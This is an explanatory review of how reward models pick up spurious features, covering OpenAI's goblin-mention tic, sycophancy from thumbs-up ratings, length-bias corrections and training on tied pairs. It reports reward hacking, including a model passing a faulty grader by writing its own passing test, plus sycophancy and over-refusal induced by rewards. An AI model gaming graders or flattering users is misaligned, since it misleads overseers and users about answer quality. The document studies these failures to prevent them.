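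To confine a habit to the prompt used in training, Zhao and colleagues penalised changes to the model's answers under its default prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut goblin mentions under the other prompts from 50.5 to 6.1 per cent, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. At OpenAI, a penalty with this effect would have spared most users the goblin mentions, but the Nerdy personality would still have made them often because the reward would still have favoured them.

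The penalty had a larger effect in a reinforcement learning experiment, where a faulty grader accepted any program that defined its own passing test. It cut cheating under the training prompt from 49.8 to 0.2 per cent of answers and kept most of the gain in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the penalty made the model less likely to try the trick and be rewarded for it. This mechanism would work less well against a word the model already uses.

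### The fixes and their critics

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 dropped. For later training, it removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out examples containing them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

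OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they tried the model in Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that people found this instruction after the model's release, and that the resulting discussion led OpenAI to publish its explanation.

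Jeremy Laird, writing for PC Gamer, called the instruction a "band aid" that left the root cause in place. This is fair for GPT-5.5, because the instruction suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command that turns the instruction off for users who want the goblin references. But OpenAI also changed the reward and the data for later models, so the criticism is less fair to its response as a whole.

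Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a broader criticism in Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026). He argued that companies under pressure to release new models have little capacity to test them, and may discover an unwanted habit only after months of training. "This time it's goblins and next time it's something else," he said. OpenAI partly answers this by saying that the investigation produced new tools for auditing its models' behaviour and fixing problems at their root, but it does not describe how they work. It is therefore unclear whether they can find a tic that nobody has named. That ability matters, since the first check covered goblins only because a researcher had suggested the word.

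### Approval and goblins compared

User approval is harder to correct for than a favourite word because it is partly informative. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Discarding the ratings would therefore remove evidence about quality along with the bias towards flattery. Mentioning goblins almost never improves an answer outside fantasy stories and similar contexts, so engineers can stop rewarding it with little loss of quality. A same-task audit of the thumbs data would probably show that agreeable answers score higher, but some of them deserve to because the user was right. The engineers would need a separate measure of correctness to tell how much of that advantage to remove.

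Sycophancy was much easier to anticipate than the goblins. A researcher had identified the risk in 2021, and a test for it at launch would probably have revealed the problem in the April update. Nobody would have thought to write a test for mentions of goblins in advance. To catch a fault like that, engineers can compare the wording of the new model's answers with the old model's, prompt by prompt, and then check whether any reward signal gives higher scores to answers with the words that have become more common.

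## Removing length bias from reward models

Length has become the standard test case for removing a spurious feature from a reward because it is easier to measure than flattery and easier to anticipate than an odd feature such as mentions of goblins. Several methods can now bring the correlation between reward and length close to zero, but recent work shows that a correction can do this and still produce a worse policy.

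### How much of the improvement was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal et al. (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained policies on three kinds of preference data using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. On WebGPT, a collection of questions with human labels, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments).

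The researchers sorted the answers into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band, to separate the effect of length from that of other features. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so about 98 per cent of the gain came from moving to longer answers. Features other than length accounted for 27 per cent of the gain on synthetic dialogues and 53 per cent on technical questions, the latter probably because those answers were already close to the length limit.

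They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest at a target length L. On WebGPT, simulated judges built from language models preferred the resulting answers to those of the original policy 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the learned reward.

Even if these judges favour long answers, that doesn't fully explain the result. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the original policy, the judges preferred it only 48 per cent of the time, although these answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-trained policy. Training on length had therefore changed something besides length. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so that the policy learned to write more descriptive answers instead.

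The obvious remedy is to balance the preference data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, little better than guessing. On the synthetic dialogues, accuracy fell by seven percentage points and the correlation hardly changed.

### Taking length out of the score

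A length penalty subtracts reward for each token while the policy trains and leaves the reward model unchanged. Singhal and colleagues tried a penalty scaled to the spread of the rewards, but the policy failed to learn on two of their three datasets. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with a fixed penalty per token, and still better results from changing the reward model itself.

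Instead of the usual single linear layer, or head, ODIN has two, which produce a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. The sum of the two scores has to predict the labellers' preferences under the Bradley-Terry model. A further term in the loss,

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length),

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers, pushes the first score to be uncorrelated with length and the second to follow it closely. The length head can thus absorb the labellers' taste for long answers, which the quality head would otherwise have to explain. Engineers then discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone. At equal answer lengths, policies trained this way scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, with or without a length penalty.

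*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) corrects for length bias without retraining the reward model. It fits a smooth curve of score against length, then subtracts the curve from the scores. To estimate the curve's height for a given answer, the method fits a straight line to the scores of the answers closest to it in length, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. Subtracting the curve assumes that, on average, true quality does not depend on length.

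Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe the operation that such methods approximate. Let Φ be a list of measurable features of an answer, such as its length and how confident it sounds, and let R̃ be the learned reward. The reward's linear reliance on these features is the set of weights g with which they best predict R̃:

g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φ R̃].

This is linear regression, with the averages E taken over the audit distribution, the fixed set of answers used for testing. To remove feature i, one subtracts its share:

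R̃′ = R̃ − gᵢφᵢ.

If the regression gives length a weight g of 0.5 points per 100 tokens, the correction subtracts 1.5 points from a 300-token answer and 0.5 from a 100-token answer. Scores of 4.0 and 3.4 become 2.5 and 2.9, so the shorter answer wins. Rerunning the regression on the same answers gives length a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. The new reward will therefore always pass an audit for length bias on those answers, and passing gives no information about how a policy trained on that reward will behave.

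### A penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws several answers to each prompt (four in this case) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong public reward model, minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They trained four policies from different random seeds for each of three λ values: 0, 4 and 8.

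They tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer. For TriviaQA, the model also stated how likely that answer was to be right. Calibration error is the average gap between this confidence and actual accuracy.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
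| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, but at λ = 8 the policy gave more wrong answers on TriviaQA and stated them with more confidence. Its confidence also predicted less reliably which answers were right. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them.

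Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where a correction removes the reward for one spurious feature and optimization shifts to another. They explain this with earlier findings that language models write more when they are uncertain, because they hedge, and that reward models give higher scores to confident answers. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging but leaves the reward for confidence in place.

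The drop in accuracy is better established than this explanation. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the increase in calibration error came from additional wrong answers. Less hedging would explain more confident answers, but it doesn't obviously explain why more of them were wrong. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence after the change, or whether the penalized policies refused more questions.

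The size of the penalty matters too. Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little length bias to remove, and λ = 8 made answers much shorter than they were originally. λ = 4 returned answers to about their original length, and the 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy was 0.47 to 0.57, which includes the original 0.56. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this unclear result to having only four seeds. The experiment is good evidence that a heavy penalty can do harm, but only weak evidence on whether a penalty that just cancels the bias does.

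They also looked for a link between length and sycophancy. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Answers that endorsed the person's conduct were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty could encourage sycophancy. In the training experiment, however, there was no clear trend in how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected.

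### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify the effects of a correction by comparing the best policy for the original reward with the best policy for the corrected reward, under the same KL penalty. They check whether the two policies differ in average true reward, and whether they differ in the average of any spurious feature other than the targeted one.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature shifts |
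|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The λ = 8 policies are classified as harmful substitution, with TriviaQA accuracy used as a proxy for the true reward. Contaminated success is the easiest outcome to mistake for a clean one, because the policy does improve and the new bias goes unnoticed.

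Overcorrection can happen because the correction subtracted too much, or because the feature was partly useful and the correction removed the useful part. Engineers can tell which by subtracting several different fractions of gᵢφᵢ. If some fraction yields a better policy than the uncorrected reward does, the full correction was too large; otherwise, it removed the useful part of the feature.

Human labellers and language-model judges respond differently to length, so whether the correction succeeds can also depend on whose answers the engineers used to estimate g.

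### Why a fixed test set cannot tell them apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The result covers ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations with length and any combination of them. It holds even if the score uses the true reward of every audit answer.

The proof constructs four cases with the same audit answers, rewards and correction, so every audit score is the same in all four. It reduces an answer to three numbers, called length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, and the learned reward is length + confidence + quality. Among the audit answers, the three numbers are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The learned reward's reliance on each number is then 1, and correcting for length leaves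 confidence + quality.

They differ only in the reference policy. In the reference policy's answers, length may be correlated with confidence or quality, but confidence and quality are uncorrelated with each other. The best policy under a KL penalty weights these answers by exp(reward/β). With normal distributions, this weighting shifts each feature's average by 1/β times the sum of its covariances with the rewarded features. For β = 1, the original reward therefore gives an average quality of 1 plus the correlation between quality and length, while the corrected reward gives exactly 1. The same holds for confidence.

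| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Average confidence, before → after | Average quality, before → after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the reference policy's longer answers tend to be better, so rewarding length was also raising quality, and the correction ends that benefit. In the two middle rows, its longer answers tend to be less confident. Rewarding length was holding confidence down, and the correction releases it. (Lamparth and colleagues use a correlation of +0.5 with confidence where the table has −0.5. Confidence then falls, which their definition also counts as a shift. Reversing the sign leaves the proof intact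 and matches what happened in their experiment.)

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. In practice, audit scores do partly predict policy performance. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimized policies against each. The reward models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation with the policies' performance of 0.75 under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under PPO. Correlations of this size help in choosing between a good reward model and a bad one, but a correction could easily score well on an audit and still make the policy worse.

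The proof also requires the audit answers to come from a different source than the reference policy. If they come from the reference policy and β is known, engineers can weight each answer by exp(reward/β) to estimate how the trained policy will behave. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference policy almost never gives. Luo and colleagues ran a similar check on robots by scoring the starting policy's own attempts. Benchmarks for reward models normally use a fixed set of answers from other models, so the theorem applies to them.

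Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A correction that halves every difference in score leaves the rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on the policy as doubling β, so the policy moves less far from the reference. An engineer might then think the correction had removed a bias when it had only weakened the training. Reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction would reveal this.

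### What evidence would be enough

A matching theorem shows that the average true reward and the average of every spurious feature under both policies are always sufficient to identify the outcome correctly. The proof is almost immediate because these quantities define the outcomes. In practice, this means engineers have to measure the policy-induced distribution, which is the answers a policy gives after optimization against the reward.

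Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the original and the corrected reward for best-of-N selection or a short training run, starting from at least two reference policies of different origins. Engineers should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. This takes more compute than scoring a fixed test set, but far less than a full training run. A harder problem is that the evaluation also requires the true reward, which nobody can observe for most open-ended prompts. A substitute such as graded correctness covers only part of what people want, and a language-model judge may share the reward model's biases.

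### Two published corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues applied this kind of test to two existing corrections for length: the calibration curve of Huang and colleagues, and a probe from Fein and colleagues (2026) that removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected its highest-scoring answer with and without each correction.

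On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. These figures pool answers to all prompts, but best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

Subtracting a length trend fitted across prompts can create a length bias within each prompt. In an invented example, one prompt gets answers of about 100 tokens that all score 0, and another gets answers of about 300 tokens that all score 2. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but a line fitted to all the answers rises by about one point per 100 tokens. Subtracting that line removes the pooled correlation between length and score, but it also introduces a penalty of about one point per 100 tokens within each prompt. The pooled correlation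 includes differences between prompts, b(x), which cancel out of every comparison a policy learns from.

The table gives the correlation within prompts on AlpacaEval, and how often a judge preferred the corrected reward model's choice to the uncorrected one's, after adjusting for length.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
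|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The calibration switched three of the reward models from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. It significantly worsened the choices of two models and improved those of two others. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it instead shifted the models towards longer answers, and all five ended up favouring them. The Allen model's accuracy there fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

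The probe did better, with significant gains on four of the five models. But on the Allen model, it brought the correlation within prompts almost to zero, and the resulting win rate was the lowest in the table. This is a reason not to rely on that correlation instead.

These results are stronger evidence that the calibration is unreliable than that it is harmful, since all its win rates were within two points of 50 per cent. Lamparth and colleagues used the default calibration strength, although the method's developers had found that a stronger setting worked better on one benchmark. In the developers' tests, DPO on calibrated scores raised length-adjusted win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points. Three of the five researchers who made the comparison had also helped develop the probe. The length adjustment is also imperfect. For one model that follows length instructions, changing only the requested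 length moved the adjusted win rate between 23 and 29 per cent.

### Thirty works without the full evidence

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, including the two they re-evaluated, the true reward appeared to fall in at least one setting, judging by the available measures. Twelve others reported a better policy but did not check whether it had picked up other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy.

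The twelve include ODIN and the causal methods of Wang and colleagues and Srivastava and colleagues. They may well have succeeded, since the lack of evidence about side effects doesn't show that they caused harm. But a length correction seems especially likely to affect confidence in the trained policy's answers, which none of the 30 works measured.

Attempts to reproduce ODIN have given weaker results than the original. Bu and colleagues (2025) found that a judge preferred the ODIN policy in 28 per cent of comparisons and the uncorrected policy in 31 per cent. However, they compared the policies after equal amounts of training, when ODIN's answers were shorter, whereas *ODIN* compares policies at equal answer lengths. In a reproduction by Kim and colleagues (2026), the ODIN policy did worse than the model it was trained from, which suggests that the training itself may have failed.

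DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to its objective. The penalty shortened the answers, but in 11 of 12 settings with a penalty, length still explained between 19 and 37 per cent of the variation in the implicit reward on the policy's own answers. With ordinary DPO, the implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on the original preference data but substantially on the trained policy's answers, so a test on the preference data alone would have missed most of the bias.

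### Unlisted features, averages and useful length

The recommended test can find substitution only in features that researchers chose to measure. Measuring length, confidence and sycophancy, for example, would not have revealed a growing tendency to mention goblins. Lamparth and colleagues accept this limit and advise researchers to claim only that they found no substitution among the features they measured. When Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three language models with a length penalty like the one in the GRPO experiment, the remaining fault they identified was excessive refusal, which is not one of the three features above.

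The classification also uses only averages. If a correction raised stated confidence from 0.8 to 1.0 on half the questions and lowered it to 0.6 on the other half, the average would stay at 0.8 and the test would record no shift. But the policy would have become badly overconfident on any questions in the first half that it gets wrong. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this matters little for length, confidence and sycophancy, because the known biases in these features mostly shift the average.

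A deeper difficulty is that length is partly relevant, so it often doesn't count as spurious under Lamparth and colleagues' definition, which resembles that of Srivastava and colleagues. Lamparth and colleagues reply that anyone who subtracts length from a reward has already declared it spurious, so the classification applies to that decision whether or not it was right. This is reasonable for judging a method by its own assumptions, but it doesn't help an engineer decide how much of the reward for length to keep.

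Bu and colleagues measured the harm done by removing too much of the effect of length on reward. They tested balanced data and the two-headed design on prompts where labellers had favoured the longer answer. Both methods reduced the correlation between reward and length, but they also more than doubled the reward model's error rate on these prompts.

Their alternative keeps ODIN's length head and adds its score back with a weight that depends on the prompt, so that length counts where the prompt calls for detail. In a single training run, a judge preferred the resulting policy in 37 per cent of comparisons and the uncorrected policy in 28 per cent. The resulting policy's answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the uncorrected policy. Because the weight must depend only on the prompt, the method cannot distinguish between two people who ask the same question but want different amounts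 of detail.

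## Why preference training rewards every correlate, and training on ties

Every correction for length starts from a feature that engineers already suspect, so it doesn't explain why preference training gives weight to irrelevant features. Biased labellers are one cause, but Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that the problem would remain even with correct labels and unlimited data. They propose adding pairs of equally good answers and choosing which one to label as better by coin flip. The case for this remedy is stronger than the case for their general claim, which depends on assumptions that do not always hold.

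### Calculating the weight on a spurious feature

Moya and colleagues analyse log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for each prompt. Training changes only the weights. The implicit reward in DPO is then also a weighted sum, and the same mathematics applies to a separate reward model with a linear score.

For a preference pair, let d be the list of feature differences, chosen answer minus rejected answer, and let w be the weights that training adds. With β = 1, the chosen answer leads by w·d and the loss is −log σ(w·d). For a small lead z,

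−log σ(z) ≈ log 2 − z/2 + z²/8.

The average loss over all pairs is therefore about

log 2 − w·m/2 + wᵀMw/8,

where m is the average of d, and M is its second-moment matrix, which holds the average product of every two entries of d. This expression is lowest at

w = 2M⁻¹m.

Collecting more pairs from the same source gives better estimates of m and M but doesn't change their true values, so training still approaches the same w.

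As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose answers have two features, quality and length. The chosen answer is on average 1 unit better and 0.6 units longer, so m = (1, 0.6). The average squared difference is 1.25 for quality and 1.36 for length, and the average product of the two is 0.6:

M = [1.25, 0.6; 0.6, 1.36].

The formula gives a weight of 1.49 for quality and 0.22 for length. A labeller who never makes a mistake could produce these weights, for instance if the better answer always wins by between 0.13 and 1.87 units of quality.

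Length gets a positive weight here because the winner's extra length is unrelated to how much better it is. Even an answer that is barely better is 0.6 units longer on average. Quality alone would give such an answer only a small lead in the score, although the labeller always picks it, and rewarding length increases that lead. (The numbers make the arithmetic easy, but they produce an average lead of 1.63, which is larger than the approximation properly allows.)

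### Mean bias and leakage

With one relevant feature c and one spurious feature s, the formula for the spurious weight is

w_s = 2(M_cc m_s − M_cs m_c) / (M_cc M_ss − M_cs²).

The two terms in the numerator correspond to the two channels that Moya and colleagues identify. The m_s term is mean spurious bias, meaning that chosen answers have more of the spurious feature on average. The M_cs term is leakage, which arises when differences in the spurious feature go along with differences in the relevant one. In the illustration, they contribute 0.75 and −0.60 to the bracket, for a total of 0.15.

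Because of the minus sign, leakage can make the reward penalize a feature that is positively correlated with quality. Suppose chosen answers are no longer than rejected ones on average, but the average product of the quality and length differences is 0.3. Length then gets a weight of −0.37. Chosen answers with the largest quality advantage tend to be longer than the rejected ones, so penalizing length makes the reward margins more even across pairs. Whether the reward favors or penalizes such a feature depends on which channel is stronger.

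The theorem covers any number of features. If either channel is present, the weights on the spurious features are "generically" not all zero. A footnote explains that the exceptions, in which the two terms cancel exactly, form a set of measure zero, so a random choice of m and M would almost never produce one.

### What the result depends on

The theorem assumes that the features are fixed, that the leads are small enough for the approximation, and that M is invertible, which rules out a spurious feature that always moves in step with the relevant ones. It also treats m and M as if they could vary independently. This last assumption matters most because one standard kind of labeller always produces the exact cancellation.

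Suppose a labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model with true weights w*, which are zero for every spurious feature. Take two answers in random order, with feature difference d. The first wins with probability σ(w*·d), so the expected difference between the chosen and the rejected answer is [2σ(w*·d) − 1]d. For small leads this is about (w*·d)d/2. Averaging over pairs gives

m = Mw*/2, and hence w = 2M⁻¹m = w*.

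The spurious weights are exactly zero, however strongly length correlates with quality. This also holds for the full logistic loss, which is lowest where the predicted probabilities match the labeller's. The weights w* achieve that match, and they are the only weights that do if the pairs vary enough to distinguish the features.

In the illustration, the length weight would be zero if the average product were 0.75 instead of 0.6. The winner's extra length would then average 0.6 times its lead in quality, and would average zero for equally good answers, so length would not help predict the winner once quality is known.

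Moya and colleagues correctly say that their theory doesn't require a Bradley-Terry labeller, since it depends only on m and M. But the labeller helps to determine m and M, so correct labels and unlimited data are not enough to produce spurious weights. Some other part of the setup must depart from the ideal case, and their experiments contain several examples.

Stopping training early can leave the spurious weights above their predicted value. The first training step moves the weights in the direction of m, the mean feature difference between chosen and rejected answers, which includes length whenever chosen answers are longer on average. Moya and colleagues ran 15,000 steps with a simulated Bradley-Terry labeller whose choices depended only on the relevant features. The spurious weights rose, then drifted down, but were still above the predicted value at the end, as we would expect if later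 training slowly undoes an early mistake. When the researchers instead drew the feature differences directly from a normal distribution with a mean they chose, without a labeller, the spurious weights rose towards the predicted value and stayed there.

Poor coverage is another reason preference training rewards spurious features. In a small reward-learning experiment with five items, only one comparison involved the spurious feature, and the two items compared also differed by the same amount in a relevant feature. Such data can determine the sum of the two features' weights but not how to divide it between them, and more comparisons of the same items would not help.

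The relevant features may also be harder to observe than the spurious ones. In the neural network experiment, a hidden quality score determined the labels. The network's relevant features were noisy versions of this score, and a shortcut feature tracked the score much more closely, so even an ideal predictor would use the shortcut. Many real cases are probably similar, since a reward model can detect an answer's length and confidence more easily than its correctness.

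### When the correlation breaks

A spurious weight does no harm while the correlation lasts. If the average spurious difference changes from m_s to m_s′ while the relevant features behave as they did in training, the average lead of the better answer changes by w_s·(m_s′ − m_s), and the DPO objective changes by about half that amount. In the illustration, if better answers become 0.6 units shorter than worse ones instead of 0.6 units longer, the average lead falls by 0.22 × 1.2 = 0.27, from 1.63 to 1.36. If the correlation merely disappears, length no longer favours either answer on average, but it still adds noise to each comparison.

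Moya and colleagues split the loss in performance after such a change into two parts. The estimation error comes from having finitely many pairs and shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so four times as much data about halves it. The shift error is the gap between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the new conditions, and more training data doesn't reduce it.

In a simulation with up to 50,000 pairs, accuracy on the training distribution rose slightly with more data, but accuracy with the spurious correlation reversed levelled off just below 50 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The simulated labels followed a Bradley-Terry model of the relevant features alone, so the spurious weights should have gone to zero with unlimited data and unrestricted weights. But the researchers capped the overall size of the weights and added a small penalty on it. A cap favours dividing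 weight between correlated features. If two features nearly always agree, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give almost the same score as 1 and 0, but their overall size is 0.71 instead of 1. This would explain some spurious weight, though not obviously an accuracy below chance.

### Adding ties

A tie is a pair of answers of equal quality. To train on ties, engineers collect tied pairs whose answers differ in spurious features, label one answer in each pair as chosen at random, and mix these pairs with the ordinary ones, which Moya and colleagues call strict preferences. The loss function stays the same.

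Random labels work because the logistic loss punishes a wrong lead more than it rewards a right one. If a model gives one of two tied answers a lead of z, its expected loss is

½[log(1 + e^(−z)) + log(1 + e^z)].

This loss is 0.69 at z = 0 and rises to 1.13 at z = 2, so training pushes the lead towards zero and stops pushing once it gets there. Because the answers differ only in spurious features, training can reduce the lead only by changing the weights on those features.

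Labels on ties are coin flips, so the average difference is zero and ties add nothing to m. They add only to the part of M that describes spurious features. Suppose we add four ties to the illustration for every strict pair, and these ties differ only in length, with an average squared difference of 1. The last entry of M, counted per strict pair, rises from 1.36 to 5.36, and the weights become 1.58 for quality and 0.05 for length. A model without length as a feature would give quality a weight of 1.6, so the ties have also corrected the weight on quality.

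Moya and colleagues prove that ties reduce the overall size of the spurious weights, measured by how much those weights make the leads vary. For the simplest case they give an explicit bound. Let α be the share of strict pairs in the mixture, λ the average squared difference of each spurious feature in the strict pairs, and σ² the same quantity in the ties. If the spurious features vary equally and independently of one another, the ratio of the new spurious weights to the old ones is at most

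αλ / [αλ + (1 − α)σ²].

If 30 per cent of the pairs are ties, and the ties vary five times as much as the strict pairs, the bound is 0.32. If ties and strict pairs vary equally, the bound is α, or 0.7.

The spurious weights are the inverse of the spurious part of M multiplied by a driving term that combines mean bias and leakage. Adding ties shrinks the inverse but also changes the driving term, so the proof needs a stability assumption, which is that the driving term doesn't grow. This holds automatically when there is only mean bias. It also holds for a single spurious feature, whose weight is 2r/(K + T), where r and K depend only on the strict pairs and T measures how much the ties vary. Increasing T can only move this weight toward zero.

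With several spurious features, the total can fall while one of the weights rises. In another invented example, chosen answers lead by 0.5 on average in both length and confident tone, neither of which affects quality. Each difference has an average square of 1, and the two differences have an average product of 0.8. Leaving quality aside, length and confidence each get a weight of 0.56. Adding four ties per strict pair that differ only in length reduces the length weight to 0.05 but raises the confidence weight to 0.96. This satisfies the theorem, but it is the substitution that Lamparth and colleagues warn about in length penalties. If the ties instead varied independently in both features, both weights would fall to 0.17.

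Varied ties are therefore safer than ties aimed at a single feature, and they can reduce the weight on features nobody has thought of. Engineers who never considered goblins would probably still collect some ties in which only one answer mentions them. But if goblins are no more common in the ties than in the strict pairs, the bound suggests that a mixture with 30 per cent ties would remove only about 30 per cent of the weight on goblins.

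Engineers could instead collect pairs in which the shorter answer is better. These pairs oppose a length bias more directly than ties do, but engineers can build such pairs only for features they have identified. Too many would also give length a negative weight, whereas ties push the weight towards zero from either side.

### From simulated features to hotel recommendations

In linear simulations with five relevant and five spurious features, the reduction in spurious weights closely followed the bound as the share of ties rose from zero to a half. The distance between the weights on the relevant features and those of a model given only relevant features also fell to about a fifth of its original value. Both effects persisted when the tied answers differed slightly in quality.

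The neural network in the next experiment received a scrambled mixture of ten relevant features, ten spurious ones and the shortcut. When trained only on strict pairs, it predicted about 25 per cent of preferences correctly under reversed spurious correlations, and this figure stayed flat as the number of pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70 per cent, although the ties had little visible effect in the smallest datasets. The network still relied considerably on spurious features, as its accuracy was about 45 percentage points higher when they agreed with quality than when they conflicted with it, down from 70 points.

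Moya and colleagues then used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other attributes, such as the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, had a 0.99 correlation with overall quality in the 5,000 training pairs. The better hotel was always labeled correct. The researchers tested the model with the correlation intact, removed and reversed.

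In some versions they added ties, which made up 30 per cent of the enlarged training set. In an informative tie, one of two nearly equal hotels had the best value on every irrelevant attribute and the other had the worst. In an uninformative tie, these attributes followed quality as usual, so the two hotels had similar values.

| Training data | Correlation intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
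| Strict pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties, 10% of them informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| With ties, 25% of them informative | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| With informative ties only | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The models trained with ties had more training pairs than the one trained without them, but this can't explain the whole gain. Training on informative ties gave almost ten points higher accuracy when the correlation was reversed than training on the same number of uninformative ties. In a separate set of runs, making ties 10 per cent of the data raised accuracy on the reversed test by 11.4 points, about half the gain from making them 50 per cent.

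One result doesn't fit the theory neatly. A model that still gives some positive weight to lobby size should do worse when the correlation is reversed than when it is absent, but the model trained on informative ties scored 86.7 per cent with the correlation reversed and 82.9 per cent with it absent. It may have learned something other than a smaller weight on each attribute, and a linear model cannot describe that.

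The hotel experiment is also a favourable test of the method, since the researchers knew which attributes were irrelevant and built the ties around them. It shows that ties can correct a known bias in a language model, but not that they correct biases nobody has identified. To address unidentified biases, Moya and colleagues suggest building rough ties across prompts, much as other researchers have made neutral pairs by swapping the question.

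### Choosing ties under a budget

Some ties teach a model more than others. If it already scores two tied answers equally, training on them changes nothing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, published in October 2026, ask which ties to use when engineers can afford to train on only some of the pool. (Related work reweights existing preference pairs by their susceptibilities, which estimate how each pair affects a reward model.)

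They first train a model on the strict pairs and measure its "spurious energy", the average square of the part of each lead that comes from spurious features. The influence of a tie is the amount by which adding it with a small weight would lower this energy. For a log-linear policy, the influence is proportional to

tanh(z/2) · a,

where z is the lead that the model gives one of the tied answers. The factor a measures whether the tie pushes the weights in a direction that lowers the energy, after the other weights have adjusted. The product can be negative, in which case the tie makes the model rely more on spurious features. For small additions the influences simply add up, so the best set of k ties consists of the k with the largest influence.

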